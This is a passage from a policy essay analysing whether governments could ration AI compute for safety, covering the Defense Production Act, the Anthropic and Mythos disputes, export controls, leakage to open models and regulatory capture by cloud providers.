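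Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips and rents 9,500 of them to ordinary customers, including 720 to the fraud ring described earlier. If it receives a rated order for 3,000 chips, it must use its 500 free chips and take 2,500 back from customers. The government has given the order priority, but the company chooses which customers lose chips. If it cuts everyone by the same percentage, the ring keeps about 530 chips, enough for some 2,200 of its 3,000 agents.

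A Commerce Department regulation lets a supplier reject a rated order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The department can override both grounds for refusal.

A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison for those responsible, or both, the same penalties as under the Controlled Materials Plan in 1943. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips rented at $10 per chip-hour earns $10,000 in about 14 hours, so only the threat of prison or a court injunction gives companies much reason to comply. Under the Act, a customer who loses chips to a rated order can't win damages from the provider for complying with the order.

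### Allocation orders

The allocation power comes closer to rationing. The Energy Department's regulations under the Act describe three kinds of allocation order.

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that it expects to receive.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it, such as using a facility for a particular purpose.
- An allotment sets the most of a material or service that anyone may devote to a given use.

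In principle, officials could use a directive to make a cloud company stop running a certain kind of agent, or an allotment to cap the chip-hours that go to it. But under the same regulations, they should turn to allocation only when rated orders can't meet defence needs or would badly disrupt the civilian economy. They may not ration goods or services at the retail level, and they should spread the burden fairly among suppliers.

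Before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the Act also requires it to make two findings, which are quoted in the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026). The material must be scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and there must be no other way to meet defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

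Title I requires these findings only for controls on civilian distribution, though some accounts apply them to every use of the title. The Pentagon can put a rating on an order for chip time without making them, but the government would have to make them before dividing inference among all American businesses.

The government has barely used its allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge cited by Rozenshtein. It did use the power during the Covid-19 pandemic to steer medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to American users.

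### Whether chips, cloud services and model access count

Chips are the easy case. The Act's definition of materials includes components and finished products, and a graphics processor is both.

Renting out chips or selling access to a model is a service. The Defense Production Act's definition of services covers work needed to develop, deliver or use an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", which is something related to a technology the president has designated as essential to the national defence. Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that the Act easily covers AI chips and cloud computing. In 2003, Congress expanded the Act's definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. The government lists information technology, which includes cloud computing, as one of its sixteen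 critical infrastructure sectors.

In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) reads the Act much more narrowly, as a way to get tangible goods in a real defence emergency. On that reading, President Biden exceeded his powers under the Act in 2022, when he used it to relieve a shortage of baby formula, and again in 2023, when he used it to require AI developers to report on their models. Mehra particularly objects to using the Act against threats that have not yet appeared.

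That objection is a minor problem for a Pentagon order for chip time. Rozenshtein notes that the government regularly uses priority ratings to buy software and IT services. The objection matters much more for a cap on the number of agents, because a cap would be meant to prevent a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet.

The president may allocate services as well as materials, but the two findings mention only "material". A government lawyer could therefore argue that rationing cloud services among civilians requires no findings. A cloud company's lawyer could reply that Congress never meant to allow civilian rationing of services without safeguards. Neither argument has been tested much, because past rationing under the Act mostly concerned goods.

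### Who was spared in 1973 and 1974

The shortages of 1973 and early 1974 provide some evidence of how priority ratings work. American industry ran short of steel, aluminium, castings, forgings and electronic components, in what GAO called the most serious shortages since the Korean War. Fasick reports that defence contractors suffered less than other companies because they had priority ratings. Some federal programmes without ratings fell behind, including ones GAO considered vital.

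The letter compares two groups but doesn't measure the size of the difference between them. Still, the finding fits the chip example. Ratings added no steel, so relief for defence contractors must have meant longer waits for someone else.

In response, GAO recommended ratings for more programmes. Congress had by then added energy projects to the Act, but officials could rate a project only if they found that it would increase or conserve domestic energy, that the materials were essential and scarce, and that the project couldn't reasonably go ahead without help. A company building offshore rigs could not get priority for steel if the country already had too many rigs.

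A compute ration would benefit from the same test. A security company asking for priority would have to show that a lack of chips was holding it back. The Commerce Department planned to judge scarcity by inventories, order volumes, delivery times and how fully producers were using their capacity. For inference, the share of rented chips in use could be a similar measure.

### An Act that expires on 11 December

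Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done 53 times by 2023. A stopgap spending law moved the latest expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of 5 December, Title I will expire in six days unless Congress acts again.

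Any extension of the Act will most likely come in another stopgap funding bill. On 3 December, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package that would combine temporary funding with the annual defence bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The White House has suggested funding the government until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If the Act keeps expiring when government funding does, its powers will last only a few months at a time, and a compute ration modelled on the wartime plan could take longer than that to set up.

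The Act has lapsed before. It expired on 20 October 1990, during the build-up to the Gulf War, and Congress didn't renew it until the following August. Mehra says President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions in the meantime. Congress then backdated the renewal to cover the gap.

A longer renewal is pending. The House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the law to 2031, and the Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would make four changes that matter for compute.

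- The government could control civilian distribution of a material for no more than one year. The president could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defence requires it.
- Civilian controls would have to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.
- Title I orders would have to be "necessary" to promote the national defence. At present, "necessary or appropriate" is enough.
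- The maximum fine would rise to $100,000, or about six days' rent for one rack.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the emergency condition as a limit on all of Title I. The bill puts that condition in the subsection on civilian distribution, so it probably would not apply to ordinary rated orders. In August, the Senate had no matching bill.

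Eighteen months would have been long enough to cover the whole run-up in chip rents from October 2025 to November 2026, but not to support a standing system for deciding which agents may run. The bill would also let agencies waive their own regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies. If AI counts as one, the rules that let a company reject a rated order might be among the first that agencies waive.

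The executive branch has kept building on Title I as the Act nears expiry. The Interior Department scheduled its rule for publication on 4 December, a week before the Act expires. The rule sets out how Interior will issue rated and allocation orders for energy, which only the Energy Department did before, and copies that department's regulations with minor edits. It took effect on publication, with comments to follow. Interior can use these powers to move energy projects ahead of other buyers of scarce equipment. Data centres might then wait longer for transformers or turbines, but the rule gives Interior no control over what runs on their chips.

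### The threat against Anthropic in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Act. The company's Pentagon contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that whether the government can compel a company depends on what it demands. It could certainly demand priority access to the same Claude that other customers use, which nobody in the dispute questioned.

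A demand for Claude without the contract's restrictions is harder to judge. The government could argue that the model and its weights would be the same and only the terms of sale would change. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service, that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that the government is therefore asking for a new product.

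Whether a product is new matters because the Act doesn't clearly let the government order something a company has never made. Some agencies have read the Act as allowing this, but Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so explicitly. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of officials who claim sweeping powers from vague wording. Rozenshtein still thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government on this demand.

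The government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a magistrate judge in New York rejected. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on a weaker law. Forced retraining might also violate freedom of speech if courts treat training a model as an editorial choice, which remains unsettled.

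Because disobeying such an order is a crime, a company that receives one would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. But the threat of an order can be enough to make a company comply. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon later labeled it a supply-chain risk.

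All three demands would have made Anthropic do more for the government. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what Claude could do, whereas a safety ration would need to add limits. The episode therefore suggests that the state has strong leverage over an AI company, but it offers little evidence about whether the state could make a company turn a customer away.

### An order to refuse

A safety ration requires someone to tell a provider not to serve a customer who is ready to pay, which is the opposite of a rated order. Title I could support this only through a roundabout argument based on the allocation power.

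If the government needed chips for defence and couldn't get enough through rated orders, it could argue that it can direct providers to free capacity by stopping certain other uses, including the dangerous agents. But this legal justification would rest on the Pentagon's need for chips, so it would disappear once chips became plentiful. A provider could also point out that 720 chips make no difference to the Pentagon.

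Officials could argue instead that stopping a dangerous agent promotes the national defence. The definition of national defence covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so this argument might work for agents attacking the power grid, but it would be hard to make for agents defrauding pensioners.

The five safety aims discussed earlier would need different orders. Courts have hardly examined allocation orders, so the last column is a rough judgement.

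| Safety aim | Order it would need | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First call for defenders | Rated orders for security companies' chip time | Small, because protecting infrastructure counts as national defence |
| Reserve for safety research | Set-aside, or a direct purchase | Showing that the research serves national defence |
| Emergency cut | Directive to stop certain agents | Showing that defence needs the capacity, or that the agents threaten it |
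| Safety conditions on compute | Allocation with conditions attached | Nobody knows how far the conditions can go |
| Cap on all agents | Allotment across the market | Findings on civilian distribution, and the ban on retail rationing |

The Act supports the two aims that direct compute towards someone much better than it supports the aims that take compute away.

Buying compute requires the least legal innovation. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government buy essential goods and services, and the Act's fund may carry over up to $750 million from one year to the next. At $10 per chip-hour, that would rent about 8,600 Blackwell chips for a year, or roughly 120 racks. This would be a tiny part of the world's supply but a large amount for academic safety researchers. Dodge proposes a larger purchase to create a public cloud for many purposes, not only safety.

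A provider ordered to refuse customers must also be able to identify them. It can close a named customer's account within minutes, but if the order only describes a forbidden use, the provider has to find the customers who fit, and companies that rent out chips usually can't. The government could learn more by using its power under Title VII of the Act to demand information from industry. Biden's reporting rule for AI developers, since rescinded by a later order, rested on this power.

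### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026, the White House tried to keep customers away from Claude Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model. Anthropic had judged it too dangerous for general release. In tests, Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Anthropic let about 50 organisations use it on their own systems, then planned to add about 70 companies.

The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the expansion, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. Officials worried that more users would mean more chances for misuse, especially since unauthorised people in an online forum had already gained access to the model. They also feared that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own work. The National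 Security Agency was among the users.

Officials including David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

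Anthropic denied the second reason. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson told reporters, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. This is a little surprising, because that same month Anthropic had cited capacity when it stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw. Both statements could be true, since seventy companies testing their own systems may need far less compute than all of Anthropic's subscribers, and Anthropic could give the companies priority.

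The government also didn't need to keep any company out to protect its own access to compute. A rated order would have put the National Security Agency first in the queue and left Anthropic free to serve the other companies with what remained. The fear of misuse was the only reason to refuse them access. But refusal also carried a security risk, because the 70 companies wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and a delay left those weaknesses in place for longer.

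The reports describe an objection, not an order under any statute. When Axios covered the objection, Anthropic said it was still in talks with the government about "bringing additional parties in", and officials were considering an executive action on the government's use of advanced models. A few days later, Anthropic's deal for the Colossus 1 data centre weakened the argument that the company lacked chips.

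This is the strongest American case so far for the third premise. The White House influenced which organisations could use a particular model during a shortage, apparently without a formal legal order. But it was dealing with a short list of named organisations and one developer that had already chosen to restrict access. An operator running an open model on rented chips would not have been on such a list.

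### Laws that already require refusal

Export controls and sanctions are much better suited than the Defense Production Act to making companies refuse customers. In November 2026, the Commerce Department extended export controls to remote use of chips (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 16 November 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Before the rule, a Chinese company could rent chips in another country without importing any.

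The rule took effect on 19 November, which shows how quickly a government can order companies to refuse customers when it already has the legal power. It doesn't depend on a compute shortage. But it sorts customers by nationality and compute use, which a cloud company can check, and not by what their agents do, so it doesn't cover an American fraud ring.

The government can use sanctions to deny compute to specific people and groups. American companies may not do business with anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list, and since 2015 the Treasury has been able to list foreigners responsible for serious cyberattacks. An American cloud company has to refuse a listed hacking group even when the company has spare chips. But the Treasury has to identify the group first, and the group can still buy compute through a front company that isn't listed.

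### The bills before Congress

Two proposals in Congress would give the government more direct power over models. The AI policy publication Transformer describes both in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

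Both bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Neither was law on 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

These are licensing powers, which work the same way whether compute is scarce or plentiful. Blocking a model would stop every agent that depends on its developer's service, including harmless ones. Blocking is a strong control on an unreleased model and needs no information about customers, but it would be much weaker for an open model that people have already downloaded. The limit on capability growth is the closest to rationing, because a regulator might enforce it by restricting the compute that a company uses for its own research agents.

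### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union has a version of the rated order for chips but not for cloud services. Under its Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can require certain chip factories to prioritize orders for critical sectors during a declared semiconductor crisis. The duty falls mainly on factories that have accepted a special EU status.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a power to refuse that applies to whole models. The Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Google, 3 per cent is billions of dollars, a much stronger deterrent than the American fine of $10,000.

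Britain relies on general emergency law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers can use these regulations to requisition property or prohibit specified activities, so they could probably order a British data centre to stop running a dangerous system. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. These powers would suit an emergency cut in the number of agents running, but not long-term rationing.

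China has the most direct rule on refusing individual users. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that finds a user breaking the law with its service must act against that user, for example by limiting or ending access. It must also keep records and report the case to the authorities. The duty covers services offered to the public in mainland China and applies even without a compute shortage or a separate order for each user. It arises only when the company notices illegal use, which under Chinese law can include a good deal of speech as well as fraud and hacking.

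The location of companies and their data centres limits what each of these governments can order. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute are subject to US law wherever their data centres are. The EU and the UK can control what those companies sell in their markets, and can inspect or close data centres on their territory, but they can't decide who uses data centres in the United States.

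## Where refused deployments can go

An order to refuse a customer binds only the companies that receive it. The fourth premise is that the customer can't simply carry on with compute from someone else. Leakage, L, measures how far that fails:

L = activity that carries on elsewhere ÷ activity refused

If a provider refuses 100 agents and 70 of them carry on with another supplier, leakage is 70 per cent and the refusal stops only 30.

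An agent that moves may have to use a weaker model. If each moved agent does a fraction q of the harm it did before, the share of the harm that remains is L × q, where L is leakage. With leakage of 70 per cent and q at one half, 35 per cent of the harm remains.

Refusal can also backfire, because an agent that moves to rented chips escapes the model company's monitoring. If monitoring would have blocked a share m of the harm, refusal prevents more harm than monitoring only when L × q is less than 1 − m. In the example, monitoring would have to block more than 65 per cent of the harm to do better than refusal. That threshold falls to 30 per cent if the agent loses nothing by moving.

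Closing one outlet does little while others stay open. If there are five outlets, each open to a random 20 per cent of refused operators, about 67 per cent of the operators can use at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Closing one outlet lowers that only to 59 per cent.

Nobody seems to have published a leakage rate for AI agents, so the evidence is indirect and comes from prices, spare capacity and the quality of substitutes.

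### Rival providers and smaller clouds

The easiest move for a refused deployment is to another seller of the same model. Epoch AI points out that Microsoft serves OpenAI's models on chips OpenAI doesn't control, and that these chips may add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's own compute. A customer OpenAI refused might get the same model from Microsoft within hours, probably at a similar price, unless the two companies shared information about refused customers.

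The delay for someone who rents chips depends on the market. In March 2026, a refused renter might have waited until August or September for new capacity. By late November, data centre operators in Asia that had counted on Chinese tenants were looking for American ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The article relies on Ronit Jain, whose startup, Liquid Compute, is building an exchange for AI computing capacity and so gains from an active market.

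On Liquid Compute's index, the price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Ornn's index was much higher, at $10.87, so a refused customer couldn't be sure of getting the lower price. At $7.19, the 720 chips that the fraud ring needs for its 3,000 agents would cost about $3.7 million a month.

Smaller clouds will also rent out very small amounts. DigitalOcean says the chips that run the largest open models come in packages of one or eight. These sellers face some scrutiny from lenders, as The Business Times reports that banks are pressing clients for details of who uses their chips. But the banks are worried about export controls, so they are looking for Chinese tenants, and an American fraud ring wouldn't stand out.

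### Open models

An operator who can't get a closed model can use an open one. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind. It can still do serious damage. Epoch AI also reported that the model turned published Firefox security fixes, which users had not yet received, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

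For ordinary agent work, the loss is probably smaller. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

Using K3 through a hosted service costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Thunder Compute, which rents out chips. Anthropic charged the same input price for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, so a refused customer might pay no more than before.

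But a hosted service can also refuse customers. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes early talks for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host K3 and give Moonshot up to 30 per cent of the revenue. If those talks succeed, many users of K3, the largest open model, would depend on companies that might already have refused them.

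### Ord's argument that open weights matter less

Ord expected heavy use of inference to make open models a smaller outlet for refused deployments, because whoever downloads a model has to pay for the inference. In the Forethought version of his essay, he concludes that open models would then be less useful to their users and less dangerous as a way of spreading risky abilities.

Kimi K3 is a good test because it is open and very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters and weights that take up about 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026) got one copy running on eight of its MI355X chips, though it aimed for a working setup rather than top speed. Yotta Labs (2026), another company that sells computing capacity, cites a recommendation of 64 or more chips.

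Eight B300 chips cost about $41,000 a month at Liquid Compute's price. Ignoring output and discounts, the same money would buy 13.8 billion input tokens from a hosted service, enough for about 15,000 of the 30-round coding jobs described earlier. Anyone running fewer than about 500 such jobs a day would save money by using the hosted service. DigitalOcean also says that a single user can't justify running K3 on cost alone.

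Ord is right that weights without chips are worth little. Hobbyists can't run K3 at home, and most companies would struggle to run it themselves. But $41,000 a month wouldn't deter a fraud scheme that earns $2 million, and a cloud company would have to scrutinise tenants with as few as eight chips to notice it.

K3 is also expensive, mainly because it is so big. Ord gave a different reason: he imagined that training would stall at about the scale of GPT-4 while models thought for longer and longer. Yotta Labs explains that only about 104 billion of K3's parameters are active for each token, so each token takes fairly little compute, but the chips have to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory. An operator with many agents can spread that fixed cost across them.

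The fixed cost may also fall. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November with 750 billion parameters and says it matches models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Z.ai publishes the weights and compresses them as tightly as Moonshot did, they would take up about 420 gigabytes and fit on two or three chips.

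Ord's argument works best when a refused operator runs many agents and needs to make up for a weaker model. If each of the fraud ring's agents had to use 14 times as many tokens, the lower of the two multiples estimated earlier, the ring would need 140 racks instead of ten. Those racks hold about 10,000 chips and would cost $52 million a month. But a fraudster who only needs fluent conversation can use the weaker model without the extra tokens.

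### Falling prices and older models

An operator who can wait has another option, because the same ability gets cheaper every year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Price of Progress* what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about threefold of that yearly fall.

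Epoch AI earlier found faster price falls, of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Gundlach and colleagues think their figure is lower partly because they count all the tokens a model uses, and a newer model may cost less per token but use many more of them.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses this trend to answer Ord. At the fastest of these rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. In a real example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen about threefold.

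Epoch AI expects limits on what small models can do, since those below some size may never make good agents, and those trained to imitate larger models tend to be brittle in ways that benchmarks miss.

Even so, the trend would quickly offset a ration that worked through price. In the earlier table, a 30 per cent cut in supply raised token prices 5.9-fold when demand responded weakly to price. If the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, an operator's bill would return to its original level in nine to thirteen months.

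The newest models don't get cheaper in this way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the frontier model of the day rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because models got bigger and reasoned for longer. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in token prices, with economy models halving in price about every 1.1 years and flagship models showing no steady fall. Users therefore soon escape a shortage if last year's abilities are enough for them, but not if they always need the best model.

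The smallest models can run at home. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A home computer can run only a few agents at a time, but it doesn't depend on a provider that could refuse them.

### Providers abroad and the November rule

The American rule on remote access to chips comes closest to a real test of the fourth premise, because it makes sellers in many countries refuse the same customers. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the licence threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre serving Chinese companies.

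On 12 November, a week before the rule arrived, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were already trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported that Moonshot also approached European data centres, mainly for inference.

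Sellers and customers pulled back quickly once the rule took effect. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings, puts the total AI cloud business delayed or cancelled at $12.58 billion and says Chinese developers may now train models at home and run inference overseas. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, so much of the effect is still to come.

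People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. Z.ai is late with GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, and the rule could push the release into 2027. But one source blamed part of that delay on American developers getting better at stopping distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers.

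These delays would make open models a weaker alternative for everyone. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average. With yearly releases, it would be six months old. That could widen the four-month gap to about seven months, unless other open developers released models in the meantime.

Older controls on shipping the chips themselves show how much can leak. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At 150 kilowatts a rack, that would be 10,000 Blackwell racks, or roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's figures. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping there. The two count differently, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan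 records where it sent them. Some of the servers are ordinary ones, but the high prices suggest that many contained AI chips.

Some leakage may also occur inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers there, though Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips each, the servers would hold 256 chips, enough to run four copies of K3 at the recommended deployment size but far too few to train its successor.

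The rule has therefore probably slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. It also made compute more available elsewhere, so in late November anyone refused it in the United States would have found it easier to obtain than a month earlier.

### Which deployments a ration could hold

A deployment is hard to move when it needs a lot of chips, runs continuously, and depends on the best model available. The table compares five cases on these three features, and its leakage column is a rough judgement.

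| Refused deployment | Best alternative | Main cost of moving | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's assistant | Hosted open model, or a small one at home | A somewhat weaker model | High |
| Fraud ring with 3,000 agents | Open model on 720 rented chips | Days of delay in a glut, months in a shortage | High |
| Cyberattack that needs the strongest model | Open model 6–7 months behind | Waiting, or many more tokens | Moderate at first, then high |
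| Company running 100,000 agents day and night | About 24,000 rented chips | Months of delay, with few possible sellers | Low |
| Automated research on frontier models | Nothing comparable | Much slower progress | Very low |

In a slack market like November's, a refused operator who needs up to about 5,000 chips could probably move to another provider. Operators who need more would have to deal with a handful of companies, which could also refuse them.

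Continuous use matters because an allocator can stop a long-running deployment at any time. A job that needs chips only once can wait for a night when demand is low or for chip rental prices to fall.

Most deployments that rationing could restrict belong to large, well-known companies, which a government can already regulate through ordinary law. The main exception is automated AI research, but the developers who do it control their own chips. If a smaller operator wants a particular dangerous ability, refusal delays them for about as long as open models take to catch up, which at the recent pace is four to seven months.

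## Who benefits from the power to ration

The deployments that rationing could restrict belong mostly to large, well-known companies. Whoever allocates the compute will often compete with those companies or buy from them, and may benefit from refusing them compute in ways unrelated to safety. The argument's fifth premise is that the allocator still uses this power for safety.

### Why a place in the ration is worth lobbying for

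In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then run mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies often want the power to keep newcomers out more than anything else the state can give them. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since 1938. Each airline had a lot at stake in that policy, while each passenger lost too little to have much reason to follow the board's decisions.

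Anne Krueger explained in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) why people put so much effort into winning licences to scarce goods. A rent is the extra income from holding a scarce right, and rent-seeking is the effort to win one. Suppose a government allots GPU-hours at $5 when the market would pay $10. A right to use 720 chips for 30 days covers 518,400 hours and is worth about $2.6 million more than it costs. If ten companies have an equal chance of winning it, each can sensibly spend up to $260,000 on lobbyists and lawyers. Together they may spend the whole $2.6 million without increasing the supply of chips.

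Krueger estimated that rents from government controls were worth 7.3 per cent of India's national income in 1964, with most of them coming from import licences. In Turkey in 1968, import licences alone created rents worth about 15 per cent of national output. The value of these rents equals the resources wasted only if people spent that full value competing for them, as Krueger assumed. Some winners probably paid bribes instead, which transfer money without using up resources, though people may then compete for the official posts that attract the bribes.

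The rule for sharing out licences also affects how much is wasted. When officials gave out import licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms gained by building factories they didn't need. If officials based compute rations on last quarter's token use, operators would gain by using tokens they didn't need.

A ration that can refuse people creates a second prize, because a company benefits when the allocator refuses its competitor.

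### Cloud companies that supply their competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers while building models of their own. They also own stakes in some of those developers. Much of the evidence about these conflicts of interest comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, read the companies' internal documents for the report. The table gives the sums that were public by January 2025.

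| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending promised by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Some of the investors also gained exclusive rights or a say in their partner's decisions. FTC staff thought a cloud company in this position might limit compute for AI developers other than its partner.

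Cloud companies learn a lot about the developers they supply. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what AI infrastructure would need. A cloud company that rationed compute for safety could make this worse, because asking operators what their agents do would reveal its competitors' plans.

One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers on steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. Another document shows that in 2023 a cloud company couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. This looks like an ordinary commercial preference for big buyers, but it still left startups without chips.

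The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the companies' documents stop in September 2024. Two commissioners dissented in part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, begins with AI's promise for innovation and economic growth.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reached firmer conclusions in July 2025, after a full investigation of the cloud market. It found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers change cloud provider in a year, and that Microsoft harmed competition by charging more for some of its business software when customers ran it on Amazon's or Google's cloud. The case involves software rather than chips, but it is a documented example of a hyperscaler putting its rivals at a disadvantage through a product they need.

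### When refusing a competitor pays

A cloud company that refuses to rent chips to a competitor loses the rent but may gain customers. Suppose a rival developer makes $2 million a year in profit from the users it serves on one rack of chips. If the cloud company refuses the rival and 5 per cent of that business moves to its own AI product, it gains $100,000 a year. If another 20 per cent moves to a developer in which it owns a quarter, its share of that profit doubles the gain to $200,000.

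At the earlier prices, refusing a customer costs about $17,000 if another takes the rack a day later, and about $1.6 million if the rack stands empty for three months. Refusing therefore pays in a shortage but loses money in a glut. A shortage also makes it cheap to refuse a competitor, not just a dangerous customer.

A supplier's stake in a developer can also protect that developer. If Google denied Anthropic chips, it would damage its own investment, which may be one reason it keeps supplying a direct competitor.

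There are two good reasons to doubt that cloud companies abuse this power. First, they really do run out of chips. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and Google was renting chips from SpaceX in the same year that it capped Meta's use of Gemini. Second, competitors want the customers that another company has refused. OpenAI courted Anthropic's unhappy users after the OpenClaw change, and Anthropic rented a whole data centre from xAI, whose developers it had banned four months earlier.

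The second reply is weakest in a severe shortage, when competitors have no spare capacity either. In late 2023, one developer told reporters that it was impossible to get AI servers from the big cloud companies without an existing contract or payment in advance.

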